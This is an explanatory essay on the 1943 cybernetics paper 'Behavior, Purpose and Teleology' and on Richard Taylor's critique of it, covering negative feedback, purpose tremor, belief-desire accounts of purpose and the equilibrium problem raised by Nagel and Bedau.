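# Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow on Purpose, and Richard Taylor's Critique

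## The 1943 definition of purposeful behavior

Teleology is the explanation of things by their ends, as in "a cat crouches in order to catch a mouse." In 1943, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. They defined purpose so that both animals and some machines could have it. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback, in which the difference between a thing's present state and its goal steers what it does next. The paper became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

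In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the definition in the same journal. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied without Bigelow, and Taylor answered them in the same issue. They disagreed about what it takes for a thing to have a goal, and about whether anyone can tell if it has one by watching what it does.

### Where the paper came from

Rosenblueth, a leading Mexican physiologist, worked at Harvard Medical School and was the chief collaborator of Walter Cannon, who coined the term "homeostasis" for the way the body keeps quantities such as its temperature nearly steady. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and met Rosenblueth at a monthly dinner where young scientists read papers on scientific method and the other diners criticized them harshly.

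Bigelow became involved through Wiener's war work. As Najafi and Galison recount in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, in September 1940 to offer his services, and he ended up working on anti-aircraft fire. Aircraft had become so fast, relative to shells, that a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. The simple method was to extend the plane's course in a straight line, but this failed once the pilot dodged. The pilot could not dodge at will, though, because too sharp a turn would make him black out or break up the plane, the controls took time to act, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. Wiener and Bigelow therefore tried to extrapolate curved paths from tracking data.

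According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1943 paper, Wiener and Bigelow's anti-aircraft predictor was not a success. But working on it forced them to treat the gunner and the pilot as parts of an engineering problem, and they came to think that voluntary human movement depends on feedback. Engineers had used negative feedback since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century. In Pickering's account, the new step was to generalize it as far as possible, across machines, animals and people.

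Teleology had a poor reputation by then. Aristotle's "final cause" was the end for the sake of which something happens, but modern readers took it to mean that a later event produces an earlier one, which no physicist could accept. Some psychologists concluded that talk of purpose was only a manner of speaking. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), Clark Hull admiringly quoted an analogy by the late Albert P. Weiss. Weiss said that one could treat raindrops as little people and say that their purpose is to reach the ocean, but this would mean only that virtually every drop gets there somehow.

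### Purpose among the behaviorists

A few American philosophers and psychologists had already tried to keep the concept of purpose without appealing to future causes or hidden minds. They treated purpose as a feature of behavior that anyone could observe.

Edwin Holt, in *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915), imagined a small water animal with a light-sensitive spot on each side of its front end. A nerve connects each spot to a fin on the opposite side of the tail. When a lamp lights the right spot, the left fin beats and the animal turns right until light reaches both spots. Both fins then beat together, and it swims straight toward the lamp. Either reflex alone would only make it spin. Holt contrasted the animal with a rocket, whose path is explained by the powder inside it. With the animal, he warned, "you will just miss the essential point if you look inside the organism",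 because its path depends on the lamp and changes when the lamp moves.

In a companion article of the same year, *Response and Cognition I*, Holt defined behavior as a release of stored energy that varies with something outside the mechanism. To find out which outside thing matters, Holt imagined removing each candidate. Strictly, a river flows toward the next lower ground rather than toward the sea, since removing the sea would leave its course unchanged. The path of Weiss's raindrop doesn't depend on the ocean either. The analogy is therefore weaker than Hull thought, because an observer can distinguish where a thing happens to end up from what its movement depends on.

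Holt's colleague Ralph Barton Perry extended the discussion to machines in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917). A house with a furnace and a thermostat offsets each disturbance to keep the temperature constant, and Perry counted this as a case of what he called complementary adjustment, the kind of response that organisms make. He thought the thermostat's human design was accidental to what it does. But he preferred to reserve the word "purpose" for behavior that can change through learning. A thermostat responds because of the stimulus, and nothing in how it works gives a reason to add that it responds because of the result. Perry thought the looser usage, which would include thermostats, was less convenient but not nonsensical.

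The psychologist Edward Tolman, in *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), thought behavior could be purposeful without learning. His example was a hungry kitten shut in a box with food outside. The kitten claws, bites and squeezes until one of these acts happens to open the door. It then eats, and the hunger that drove the struggle goes away. Tolman thought behavior was purposeful if varied acts continued until one of them removed their original cause, even if the kitten got no better at escaping. In an autobiographical sketch that Ritchie reprinted in *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), Tolman credited Perry with the idea that one cannot describe behavior without mentioning purpose.

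Wiener had been a graduate student at Harvard while Holt and Perry taught there. The evidence that they shaped the 1943 paper is circumstantial, since the paper cites no one, but its view of purpose closely resembles theirs. Holt found purpose in the relation between an animal and an outside object, whereas Tolman held that a kitten is purposeful because of a "determining adjustment", a persisting state inside it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to follow Holt on this point but did not always succeed.

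### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues start with a choice of method. The behavioristic method studies an object through its outputs, meaning any change the object produces in its surroundings, and the relation of those outputs to its inputs, meaning any outside event that modifies the object. It leaves out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. The functional method studies exactly that internal structure and organization, and treats dealings with the surroundings as incidental. (The word "functional" is a trap for later readers, who may expect it to mean something about what a thing is for.)

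Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define behavior as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. This covers almost everything, so they narrow it through a series of divisions.

The first distinction, between active and passive behavior, depends on the source of the energy. In active behavior, the object itself is the source of the energy in its output, even if it took that energy in and stored it earlier. A thrown stone is passive because its energy came from the thrower. A soaring bird is also passive because it controls energy that stays in the air around it. This definition of active behavior is close to Holt's condition that behavior releases stored energy.

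"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behavior into purposeful and purposeless, or random, behavior. An act is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the acting object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with some other object or event. For example, a torpedo reaches such a condition when it hits a ship, and a cat does when it catches a mouse.

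Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow use three examples to argue that not every machine is purposeful, even though somebody built it for something. People design a roulette wheel so that its behavior will have no purpose. A clock has a purpose for its owner and moves in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't tend toward any final condition. A gun can serve an aim, but someone can also fire it at random, so hitting a target is not intrinsic to how the gun performs. They do call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful. Engineers call such a machine a "servomechanism".

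Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow further divide purposeful behavior by whether it involves feedback, a word engineers use in two senses. In positive feedback, part of a device's output returns to its input with the same sign, as can happen in an amplifier, and adds to the signal without correcting it. In negative feedback, the margin of error with respect to a goal controls the object, and signals from the goal restrict outputs that would otherwise overshoot. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback teleological. Their examples of purposeful behavior without feedback are a snake striking at a frog and a machine set to hit a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. The snake strikes so fast that a nerve impulse probably could not travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles in time to alter the strike.

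Oddly, that argument about nerve impulses is a functional one, since it concerns what happens inside the snake. An observer who wanted to stay with the behavioristic method could move the frog after the strike had begun and see whether the snake's head followed.

The last division is between predictive and non-predictive behavior. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, without predicting. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Wiener and Bigelow's gunnery problem was also second-order, with a plane and a shell both in motion. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of higher order still. Both the senses and the nervous system limit prediction. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict,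 because it gets information from smell about distance but not about time. They guess that a rat or a dog cannot manage a third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals, but they report no experiment testing this.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow acknowledge that their scheme is arbitrary. Each division picks out one feature that interested them and groups together everything that lacks it, and they note that behavior could also be divided into linear and non-linear. They chose these divisions partly because the same analysis then applies to machines and organisms. They claim no further likeness. Under the functional method, the differences are deep. Organisms are largely protein and other colloids, while machines are largely metal. A television receiver forms its picture by scanning one point at a time, whereas a human eye has about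 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working at once.

### Purposeful is the wider word

In the 1943 paper's classification, "teleological" is a narrower term than "purposeful" and means controlled by negative feedback. A snake's strike, for example, is purposeful but non-teleological. The usual summary, that the paper equated purpose with negative feedback, misses this distinction. The confusion began early. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, from the first years of cybernetics, uses the phrase "purposeful, or teleological" in its account of the argument, as though the words were interchangeable.

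Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow are partly to blame for the confusion about whether purposeful behavior requires negative feedback. Just after introducing feedback, they write, "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." A few lines later, they introduce a class of purposeful behavior that has none.

It seems better to treat the sweeping statement as a slip and keep the classification, since the paper's closing pages again restrict "teleological" to purposeful reactions that are controlled by their own error. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow justify the sweeping statement by saying that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time" to direct the behavior. This could mean that all purposeful behavior needs a signal from the goal at some point, while teleological behavior needs signals throughout. The snake meets the weaker requirement, because it saw the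 frog before it struck. But a single look before the start is not negative feedback as they have just defined it, since no error corrects the movement while it is under way. The machine that cannot sense light fails even the weaker requirement, because whoever aimed it got the signal from the luminous target and the machine never did.

This matters for judging objections. A purposeful act without any feedback would refute the usual summary, and the authors had supplied one themselves.

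### Interpretation and physiological fact

The words "may be interpreted" raise a harder problem because they leave open who does the interpreting and by what rule. If a purpose is there whenever somebody can read one in, then purpose is observer-relative, meaning that an object has a purpose only given someone's description of it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow saw the difficulty and even called their definition "operationally largely meaningless", but they kept it because they thought the concept useful.

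Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow begin their defense with voluntary action. A person who decides to drink selects the purpose, getting the glass to the mouth, and the movements follow automatically. The person doesn't choose which muscles to contract, by how much, or in what order. Rosenblueth and colleagues conclude that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact", not an arbitrary interpretation. They use this to explain why experimental physiologists fail to reproduce a voluntary act when they stimulate the motor areas of the cortex. The stimulation sets off the output pathways without setting off a purpose.

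This may well be right about people, but it conflicts with the rest of the paper. Awareness of one's own voluntary activity is introspection, which is not part of the study of outputs and inputs. A physiological fact about what someone has selected concerns what happens inside the person, so it belongs to the functional method. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also do not explain how the argument extends from the drinker to the torpedo, which nobody supposes is aware of choosing anything. If the torpedo is *intrinsically* purposeful, something else must make it so, either the error-correcting mechanism inside it or the way its course changes when the target moves.

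A charitable reader can take "may be interpreted" to mean "the evidence warrants interpreting". Purpose would then be an objective matter about which observers could be wrong, and the torpedo's changes of course would be good evidence of it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow probably wanted this reading, but they gave no rule for when the evidence is good enough. Taylor criticized this gap in 1950, using broken clocks and weighted roulette wheels as examples.

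### When correction makes things worse

Feedback does not guarantee success. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers toward a moving light. If it overshoots badly, the light reaches it more strongly from the other side and drives it back harder, so it overshoots even further. The swings grow and the machine misses the light.

A toy calculation shows where the trouble starts. It is an added illustration and does not come from the 1943 paper. Let *e* be the present error, the distance from the goal with a plus or minus sign for the side. At each step the machine corrects a fraction *k* of that error, which leaves

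next error = *e* − *ke* = (1 − *k*)*e*.

After *n* steps the starting error has been multiplied by (1 − *k*) *n* times over. From a starting error of 8:

| Fraction corrected, *k* | Successive errors | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | steady approach |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | overshoots, but by less each time |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | overshoots by more each time |

The error shrinks when *k* is between 0 and 2. At 2 the machine swings between 8 and −8 forever, and above 2 the swings grow. In the last row every correction points toward the goal but is too big. In real machines the cause is often delay. By the time a correction takes effect, the error has changed sign, so the correction adds to the error it was meant to cancel. This is what Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow mean when they say that poorly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

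Wiener and Bigelow knew about such oscillation from engineering, and they asked Rosenblueth whether there was a disorder in which a patient trying to do something like pick up a pencil overshoots and goes into an uncontrollable swing. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. Physicians called it purpose tremor and often found it with injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

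The paper describes a patient with cerebellar damage who shows no obvious disturbance at rest. When asked to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the patient makes wider and wider swings as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to a machine with undamped feedback. From that analogy alone, without measurements, they suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement. Patients with tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis that damages the nerves carrying information about limb position, lose feedback, whereas cerebellar patients have too much. They cannot pick up a pencil unless they watch what they are doing.

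The tremor case also bears on the problem of interpretation, because the patient plainly has a purpose but the swinging hand alone is poor evidence of it. An observer knows the purpose because someone asked the patient to drink, or because people generally drink from glasses.

### No causes in the future

Suppose a torpedo turns left and hits a ship ten seconds later. In negative feedback, the torpedo turns because the ship lies to the left of its heading at that moment, and this difference moves the rudder. The explanation doesn't require the later hit to cause the earlier turn, as a final cause of the discredited kind would. It would be the same if the ship got away.

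Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then make a much broader claim, that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality, initial or final." They add that teleology is compatible with determinism and is opposed only to non-teleology. Because they decline to discuss causality at length, readers have to work out what it could mean for a purpose to have nothing to do with causes of any sort, and there are three ways to interpret the claim.

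Perhaps they were contrasting linear causation with the circular causation of a feedback loop, where output returns as input. That contrast would fit teleological behavior, but the claim is about purposeful behavior, which includes the snake's strike, and the strike has no feedback loop.

Or they may have meant that calling behavior purposeful, such as the torpedo's run, only describes its pattern, and that explaining its cause is a separate task. This reading fits their advice that a teleological study is useful if it avoids problems of causality and only investigates purpose. It also gives the concept of purpose rather little content, and it leaves open how much they meant to exclude by "causality".

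On the third reading, causality belongs to the functional study of an object's internal workings and purpose to the behavioristic study of its relations with its surroundings, so asking how a purpose can cause an earlier event confuses the two methods. This reading has the best support in the text, because the paper ends by contrasting causality, as a one-way "functional relationship", with teleology, which concerns behavior. But that support is uncertain, because "functional relationship" may have its ordinary mathematical sense of one quantity depending on another, with no reference to the functional method.

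None of the three fully supports the claim. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines an input as an outside event that *modifies* the object, and it describes signals from the goal as guiding the object's activity. Those are causal words, and the behavioristic method cannot do without them. The definition does support a narrower claim, that calling behavior purposeful, or teleological, never requires a cause that comes later than its effect.

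## Richard Taylor's objections and the reply of Rosenblueth and Wiener

In *Cybernetics* (1948), which found readers well beyond the sciences, Wiener traced his research program back to the 1943 paper. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, gave this as his reason for examining the paper seven years after it appeared, saying that its ideas had acquired an importance not wholly apparent in 1943.

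Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) complained in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that there was "little, if anything" in the original paper to which Taylor, who was at Brown University, did not object. They listed his targets as their criteria for purpose, their definition of behavior, their use of the word "correlation", their distinction between the vague and the general, and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. Taylor's rejoinder was more cordial. He thought they had clarified their view considerably, but that fundamental questions remained.

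### The stopped clock and the weighted wheel

Taylor argued that the 1943 definition made purpose trivial, because things that plainly have no purpose satisfy it. One of his examples was a clock that happens to break down at midnight on January 1. The argument runs as follows:

1. Behavior is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings.
2. Active behavior is purposeful if someone may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event.
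3. The broken clock reaches a final condition, and its stopping coincides with the start of the year.
4. So the clock's behavior is purposeful.

Since nobody believes the conclusion, something must be wrong with the definition. Taylor thought its terms were too loose. Even a static object "behaves" by the 1943 definition if other things move around it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used the word "correlation" only once and never defined it, so Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, anything that stops is correlated with something, since it must stop at some place and time.

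Taylor mentioned a stricter sense of "correlation", a constant relationship between *kinds* of things, but he didn't think the choice of sense affected the 1943 argument. It seems to, because clocks don't generally stop at New Year, so one clock that did isn't correlated with anything in the stricter sense. Holt's test from 1915, in which an observer imagines removing the outside thing, gives the same result. If the calendar had put New Year in March, the clock would still have stopped at the same moment.

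Taylor's other example, a roulette wheel with a weight added, is harder to dismiss. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had said that people design roulette wheels to be purposeless. Suppose the weight makes the wheel stop in the same position on every spin, wherever it starts. That is no coincidence, and repeating the observation only strengthens the case for calling the wheel purposeful.

The 1943 scheme already ruled out purpose in the weighted roulette wheel, but not in the clock. Only active behavior, in which the object supplies its own energy, could be purposeful. The croupier's hand supplies the wheel's energy, so the wheel is passive, like a thrown stone. A clock with a wound spring stores its own energy, so it counts as active.

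Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up this answer. They widened their scheme to include passive purposeful behavior, such as that of a compass needle. The needle has no energy of its own to use, but it swings back toward north if someone pushes it aside. They now used "teleological" to describe the purposes of certain active objects, such as the torpedo.

Rosenblueth and Wiener thereby concede the point about the wheel. If a needle is purposeful because it keeps returning to north, it's hard to see why a wheel that keeps returning to its heavy side isn't, and the same goes for a pendulum or a marble in a bowl. They could accept all of this without contradicting themselves. But in 1943 they had wanted "purposeful" to distinguish a torpedo from a roulette wheel, and in its broader sense the word no longer does that if the wheel is weighted. They now have to make the distinction with "teleological",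 which requires negative feedback.

In his rejoinder, Taylor also pointed out that the psychologist Stevenson Smith had described many cases of that narrower class in 1914 and called them simply "auto-adjustment", without mentioning purpose. He added that Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis more than thirty years earlier, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples. If Smith could describe the same machines fully without the word "purpose", calling them purposeful adds nothing to the description. Rosenblueth and Wiener would have said that it usefully groups torpedoes with cats, which is a fair answer, but not to someone who thinks that a cat has a purpose in a sense in which a torpedo doesn't.

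### The pursuing car

A torpedo that sinks a ship also uses up its fuel, makes a loud noise and scatters the nearby fish. Taylor asked how anyone could pick out one result of an inanimate process as its goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He argued that such a process has many results and that the 1943 definition gives no rule for choosing among them. In practice, people choose by thinking of what somebody, in this case the navy, wants. On this argument, the torpedo's goal is observer-relative, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were wrong to call the torpedo *intrinsically* purposeful.

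The philosopher C. J. Ducasse had made a similar point about the body in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* in 1926. After an animal drinks, the proportion of salts in its blood returns to normal. Ducasse argued that people call this an "end" rather than an "effect" only because they are interested in it and want it to happen. He added that it's easy to see a purpose in survival if one looks only at survivors. In his example, a pious man saw that all the soldiers in a hospital ward had wounds in non-vital organs and took this as evidence of God's mercy, but the soldiers with wounds in vital organs were in the graveyard.

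Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that human purposes are irrelevant. According to Rózsahegyi's 1969 Hungarian article on the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, they named the goals of several machines without referring to any designer. The goal of a torpedo that homes on sound is the source of the sound, that of a light-seeking machine is the light, and that of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit.

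These examples suggest a rule for deciding which of a machine's results is its goal, though Rosenblueth and Wiener may not have put it this way. The goal is whatever the machine's course depends on. The torpedo turns when the sound source moves, but not when the fish do. The rule also gives answers that the designers would dislike, which is a good sign that it doesn't depend on their purposes. If a ship drops a noisemaker overboard and the torpedo follows that instead, the torpedo is still pursuing its goal, even though the navy wanted it to hit the ship.

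Rosenblueth and Wiener also required that purpose be "recognizable from the nature of the act", and not from any study of the acting object's structure or speculation about it. They illustrated this with a passage that later became an epigraph to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control. In it, a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behavior if the car had mechanical sense organs and controls instead of a human driver. They expected the answer "none". If the two cars behave alike and the one with a driver is purposeful, then so is the other.

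Taylor's rejoinder discussed the same car. As Rózsahegyi reports it, a car follows a pedestrian, gets closer and perhaps hits him. The driver may have wanted to run him down or only to frighten him, or the brakes may have failed. In the last two cases, hitting him was nobody's purpose. The car moves in the same way each time, so its behavior does not determine the purpose.

The example seriously weakens Rosenblueth and Wiener's argument, because they had described their car as having a "clear purpose" before they asked the question. An observer who had only seen the car move could not justify calling its purpose "clear". Anyone who thinks the purpose is obvious is probably relying on knowledge of drivers.

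But Taylor's three cases look alike only on one stretch of road, and an observer could learn much more by varying the circumstances. If the brakes have failed, the driver will presumably steer away from the pedestrian if there is room. A driver who wants to frighten the pedestrian will swerve or brake at the last moment, unlike one who wants to kill him. Even if the pedestrian escapes through a doorway before then, these two drivers still differ in what they *would* have done. Rosenblueth and Wiener could say that this difference is behavioral in a broad sense, and that two mechanical cars set to do different things at a distance of one yard would differ in the same way.

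Taylor is right that one cannot in general recognize a purpose from a single act. But to refute the more careful view, he would need to show that two agents could have different purposes and still behave alike in every possible circumstance, and he hasn't. Rosenblueth and Wiener have the stronger argument about the two cars, because nothing in Taylor's example distinguishes the driver from the mechanism. A mechanical car could also have been built to frighten, and its brakes could fail.

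One weakness in Rosenblueth and Wiener's case is that behavior can be good evidence of a purpose without being the purpose, as a rash is evidence of measles. The purposive behaviorists had already quarreled over this. Tolman claimed to identify purpose in behavior itself until his student Zing-Yang Kuo accused him of inferring it. By 1928 Tolman had conceded that he inferred it, but he said the inference was objective and needed no introspection. That position is easier to defend than the requirement in the 1950 reply, and it allows purposes to be states inside the agent.

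In a footnote to his rejoinder, Taylor adds that an agent need not wait and watch his own behavior to find out what his purpose is. This is especially awkward for Rosenblueth and Wiener, because in 1943 they appealed to a person's awareness of choosing to drink.

### The Holy Grail

Knights looked for the Holy Grail, and on the usual view there was no Grail to find. Taylor used them against the claim that a goal guides behavior by sending signals:

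1. If behavior is purposeful, the agent gets signals from the goal at some time.
2. Nothing gets signals from an object that doesn't exist.
3. The knights' search was purposeful, and the Grail didn't exist.
4. So some purposeful behavior gets no signals from its goal, and the claim in the first premise is false.

The first premise comes almost word for word from Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who wrote that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time". Their snake receives such signals, but the knights never do. Taylor's other cases included the alchemists' search for the philosopher's stone and the growth of an organism toward an adult form that doesn't exist yet. He also thought that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had misdescribed even the torpedo, because its aim is the *destruction* of the ship, which has not yet happened while the torpedo is running.

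In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler restated the difficulty by asking what the "goal" in the 1943 paper could be. He argued that a final condition comes too late to send signals that guide the behavior, while an object that could send them may not exist.

The torpedo is the weakest of these examples. Rosenblueth and Wiener can say that its goal is the sound source, which exists, and that the destruction of the ship is the navy's goal. This isn't quite enough, because they allowed in their reply that a light-sensitive machine may have a positive or a negative goal, meaning that it may seek the light or avoid it. As Rózsahegyi points out, the light is the same object for both machines, and the signals may be the same too. The machines differ in the relation to the light that each tends to bring about. The goal must therefore be a condition, such as being near the light or far from it,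 and not just the light itself. Scheffler's problem then returns, because that condition doesn't exist until the machine reaches it.

Perry had addressed the problem of the missing goal in 1918. He wrote that someone hunting for a pin isn't hunting for any particular pin, and can keep hunting even if there isn't one in the room. He compared the hunt to a lock and the finding of a pin to a key that may not exist. The lock has a definite shape, so one can say which key would fit it. But the shape belongs to the lock, so Perry had to say that the hunter has an inner "propensity" that finding a pin would satisfy.

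A defender of the 1943 paper might appeal to its definition of purposeful behavior, which says only that the behavior may be interpreted as *directed* to a final condition and doesn't require that condition ever to exist. This defense keeps the definition but gives up the sentence about signals. It also doesn't explain what makes the search a search for the Grail rather than for some other cup that doesn't exist. Holt's test doesn't help, since there is no Grail to remove. The knights' route would change if they heard a new rumor about where the Grail was, so it depends on what they have heard and believe.

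The problem with the knights also arises in ordinary negative feedback, which was supposed to be the clearest case. Rózsahegyi describes a motor that turns a ship's rudder. One device produces a voltage that represents how far the helmsman has turned the wheel, and another produces a voltage that represents the rudder's actual position. A third subtracts one voltage from the other, and the amplified difference drives the motor until the two voltages are equal. While the rudder is moving, the position it is going to is not yet actual and sends no signals. The apparatus instead contains a voltage that represents that position, which engineers call the reference signal.

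Rózsahegyi concludes that the reference signal is the machine's inner goal, and this seems the right repair. The machine needs a standard to compare itself with and information about its present state, but it doesn't need a signal from an external goal. The repair also deals with growing organisms and Grail-seekers in principle, provided something inside them serves as the reference signal. Rózsahegyi adds that people still supply the content of a machine's goal, since the voltage represents a certain course only because someone built the apparatus and turned the wheel.

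Taylor wins this exchange. "Signals from the goal" was a poor description of how negative feedback works. The better description refers to a component inside the machine that sets the standard, and Rosenblueth and Wiener had ruled out using internal components to recognize purpose. They could partly answer him by pointing out that an observer can often discover the standard from outside. For example, a toilet tank refills to the same level however much water is drained from it. An observer might even hand a knight various cups and see which one ended his search for the Grail. But a good forgery could also end the search, and the experiment would then have revealed what the knight thought the Grail was like.

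### Belief and desire

Rosenblueth and Wiener rebuked Taylor for criticizing their conception of purpose without offering his own, and they thought the omission weakened his criticisms. Taylor accepted the rebuke but denied that his criticisms were weaker for it. He was right, because a critic doesn't need a better definition to show that an existing one wrongly counts a broken clock as purposeful. Taylor then supplied a definition of his own.

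Taylor held that behavior is purposeful if it comes from a desire for some future state and a belief about how to bring it about. He credited this analysis to Ducasse, who had stated it more fully. Ducasse held that an act is purposeful only if the agent believes some law, for example that if X occurs then Y will occur. The agent must also desire Y, and the belief and desire must jointly cause the agent to do X.

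This account deals with most of the cases so far. The stopped clock and the weighted wheel have no beliefs or desires, so they have no purpose. The driver whose brakes failed did not want to hit anyone. The knights wanted the Grail and believed that searching might lead them to it, and they could do both even if the Grail did not exist. Ducasse wrote that in a teleological explanation the dependence of the result on the act figures "not as something true, but only as something believed". The account also needs no cause in the future, because the belief and the desire both come before the act.

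Self-regulating machines fail the test. Ducasse's example was a water tank with a ball float, the device in most toilets. Drawing off water lowers the float, which opens a valve. The incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes, so the disturbance causes its own repair. Ducasse called the process automatic but "purely mechanical", because he distinguished automatism from purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener would have counted the same tank as teleological if its behavior was active.

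Animals are more difficult. Ducasse contrasted a prospector digging for gold with a squirrel storing nuts. The prospector wants gold and believes that digging will probably turn some up, so his digging is purposeful. Ducasse thought nobody would say that the squirrel believes the nuts will save it from starving next winter, or that it has any present desire about next winter, so its storing isn't purposeful. That may be right about surviving the winter, but the squirrel could still have a nearer purpose, such as getting this nut into that hole. Similarly, Tolman's kitten presumably wants to get out of its box, but during its first attempt it probably has no belief about which of its acts will open the door. On a strict reading, its struggle wasn't purposeful until it had learned how to open the door.

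Taylor explained in a footnote that he used "belief" broadly. He wrote that if a chair collapses under a man, one may say the man believed it would hold him, even though he had not given the chair a thought, and that similar remarks apply to desire. This is a sensible way to talk about people, since most of their beliefs are of this kind. But the main evidence that the man believed the chair would hold him is that he sat down without testing it. By the same standard, the squirrel believes that the nuts will stay where it puts them, and one could say that a torpedo chasing a noisemaker believes there is a ship ahead. Taylor would surely have rejected the claim about the torpedo, but his broad sense of "belief" gives him no obvious reason to. If he narrows it to exclude the torpedo, he risks excluding the man on the chair.

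Ducasse said it made no essential difference to his definition whether one described belief and desire in terms of consciousness or in terms of neurons and nerve currents. If they are neural mechanisms, then an act is purposeful when those mechanisms produce it, and mechanism and teleology are compatible. He insisted that inanimate nature has no beliefs or desires, but he didn't say what makes a neural mechanism a belief, so we can't tell from his definition whether a mechanism made of wires could be one.

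Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of the pursuing car therefore still largely stands. Taylor can say that the car with a driver is purposeful because the driver has a belief and a desire. But to deny that the driverless car is purposeful, he has to show that nothing in its controls amounts to a belief or a desire, and he needs an account of what beliefs and desires are to show that.

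## Telling goal-seeking apart from settling into equilibrium

Suppose a cup of coffee is 64 degrees warmer than the room and loses half of the excess every twenty minutes. The excess falls to 32 degrees, then 16, then 8. A controller that corrects half of its error at each step produces the same numbers, because the same equation describes both. If someone adds hot coffee when the excess is 16 degrees and raises it to 40, it falls again, to 20, 10 and 5. Iced coffee warms to room temperature in the same way. But nothing in the cup senses the room's temperature or compares it with anything, and hardly anyone thinks the coffee is trying to reach room temperature.

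Taylor's weighted roulette wheel had raised the same problem, and Rosenblueth and Wiener made it worse by allowing that a compass needle is purposeful. Philosophers sympathetic to cybernetics then looked for a purely descriptive test, based only on causes and structure, that a thermostat would pass and a marble in a bowl would fail. Mark Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. An equilibrium system returns to a resting state or a steady cycle after a disturbance, and Bedau doubts that any descriptive test can separate equilibrium systems that have goals from those that don't.

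### Plasticity and persistence

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, relied on two marks of goal-directedness in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in lectures in 1977. Behavior is *plastic* with respect to an end if the system can reach that end by different routes or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if the system adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the end. One of his examples was the proportion of water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 percent. In Bedau's simplified version, when the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and the muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the proportion is about right again.

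A marble in a bowl has both marks. It reaches the bottom from any side and rolls back if someone flicks it away. Nagel knew that physics is full of such cases. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he pointed out that one can state classical mechanics in teleological language by using extremal principles, which identify a path as the one along which some quantity is, for instance, smallest.

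If we accept that marbles and coffee have goals, we face Nagel's objection that the label would fit "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau added that a defective system would count as directed to the wrong goal. For example, a thermostat with a faulty sensor may hold a room at 30 degrees when the dial is set to 20. Its behavior is plastic and persistent with respect to 30, but most people would say it is failing to reach 20.

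Nagel therefore added a condition, following the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff. The variables that govern the system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur at the same moment as any value of the others. A simple pendulum fails this condition because the position of the bob fixes the force that pulls it back. A kidney could in principle work at any rate whatever the state of the blood, and the link between the two depends on the organism.

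### Bedau's pendulums

Nagel didn't make clear which variables had to be independent. Bedau tries several readings and, for each one, looks for a system that meets the requirement without having a goal.

Requiring a goal-directed system to have two independent variables of any kind seems too weak a test. It excludes the simple pendulum and the marble, but it admits a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the local temperature, since nobody can work out the temperature from the force of gravity. It also admits a pendulum hung from a drifting balloon, because air pressure controls the balloon's altitude, which affects the pull of gravity. Neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Most real pendulums would pass too, since factors like air resistance vary independently of gravity.

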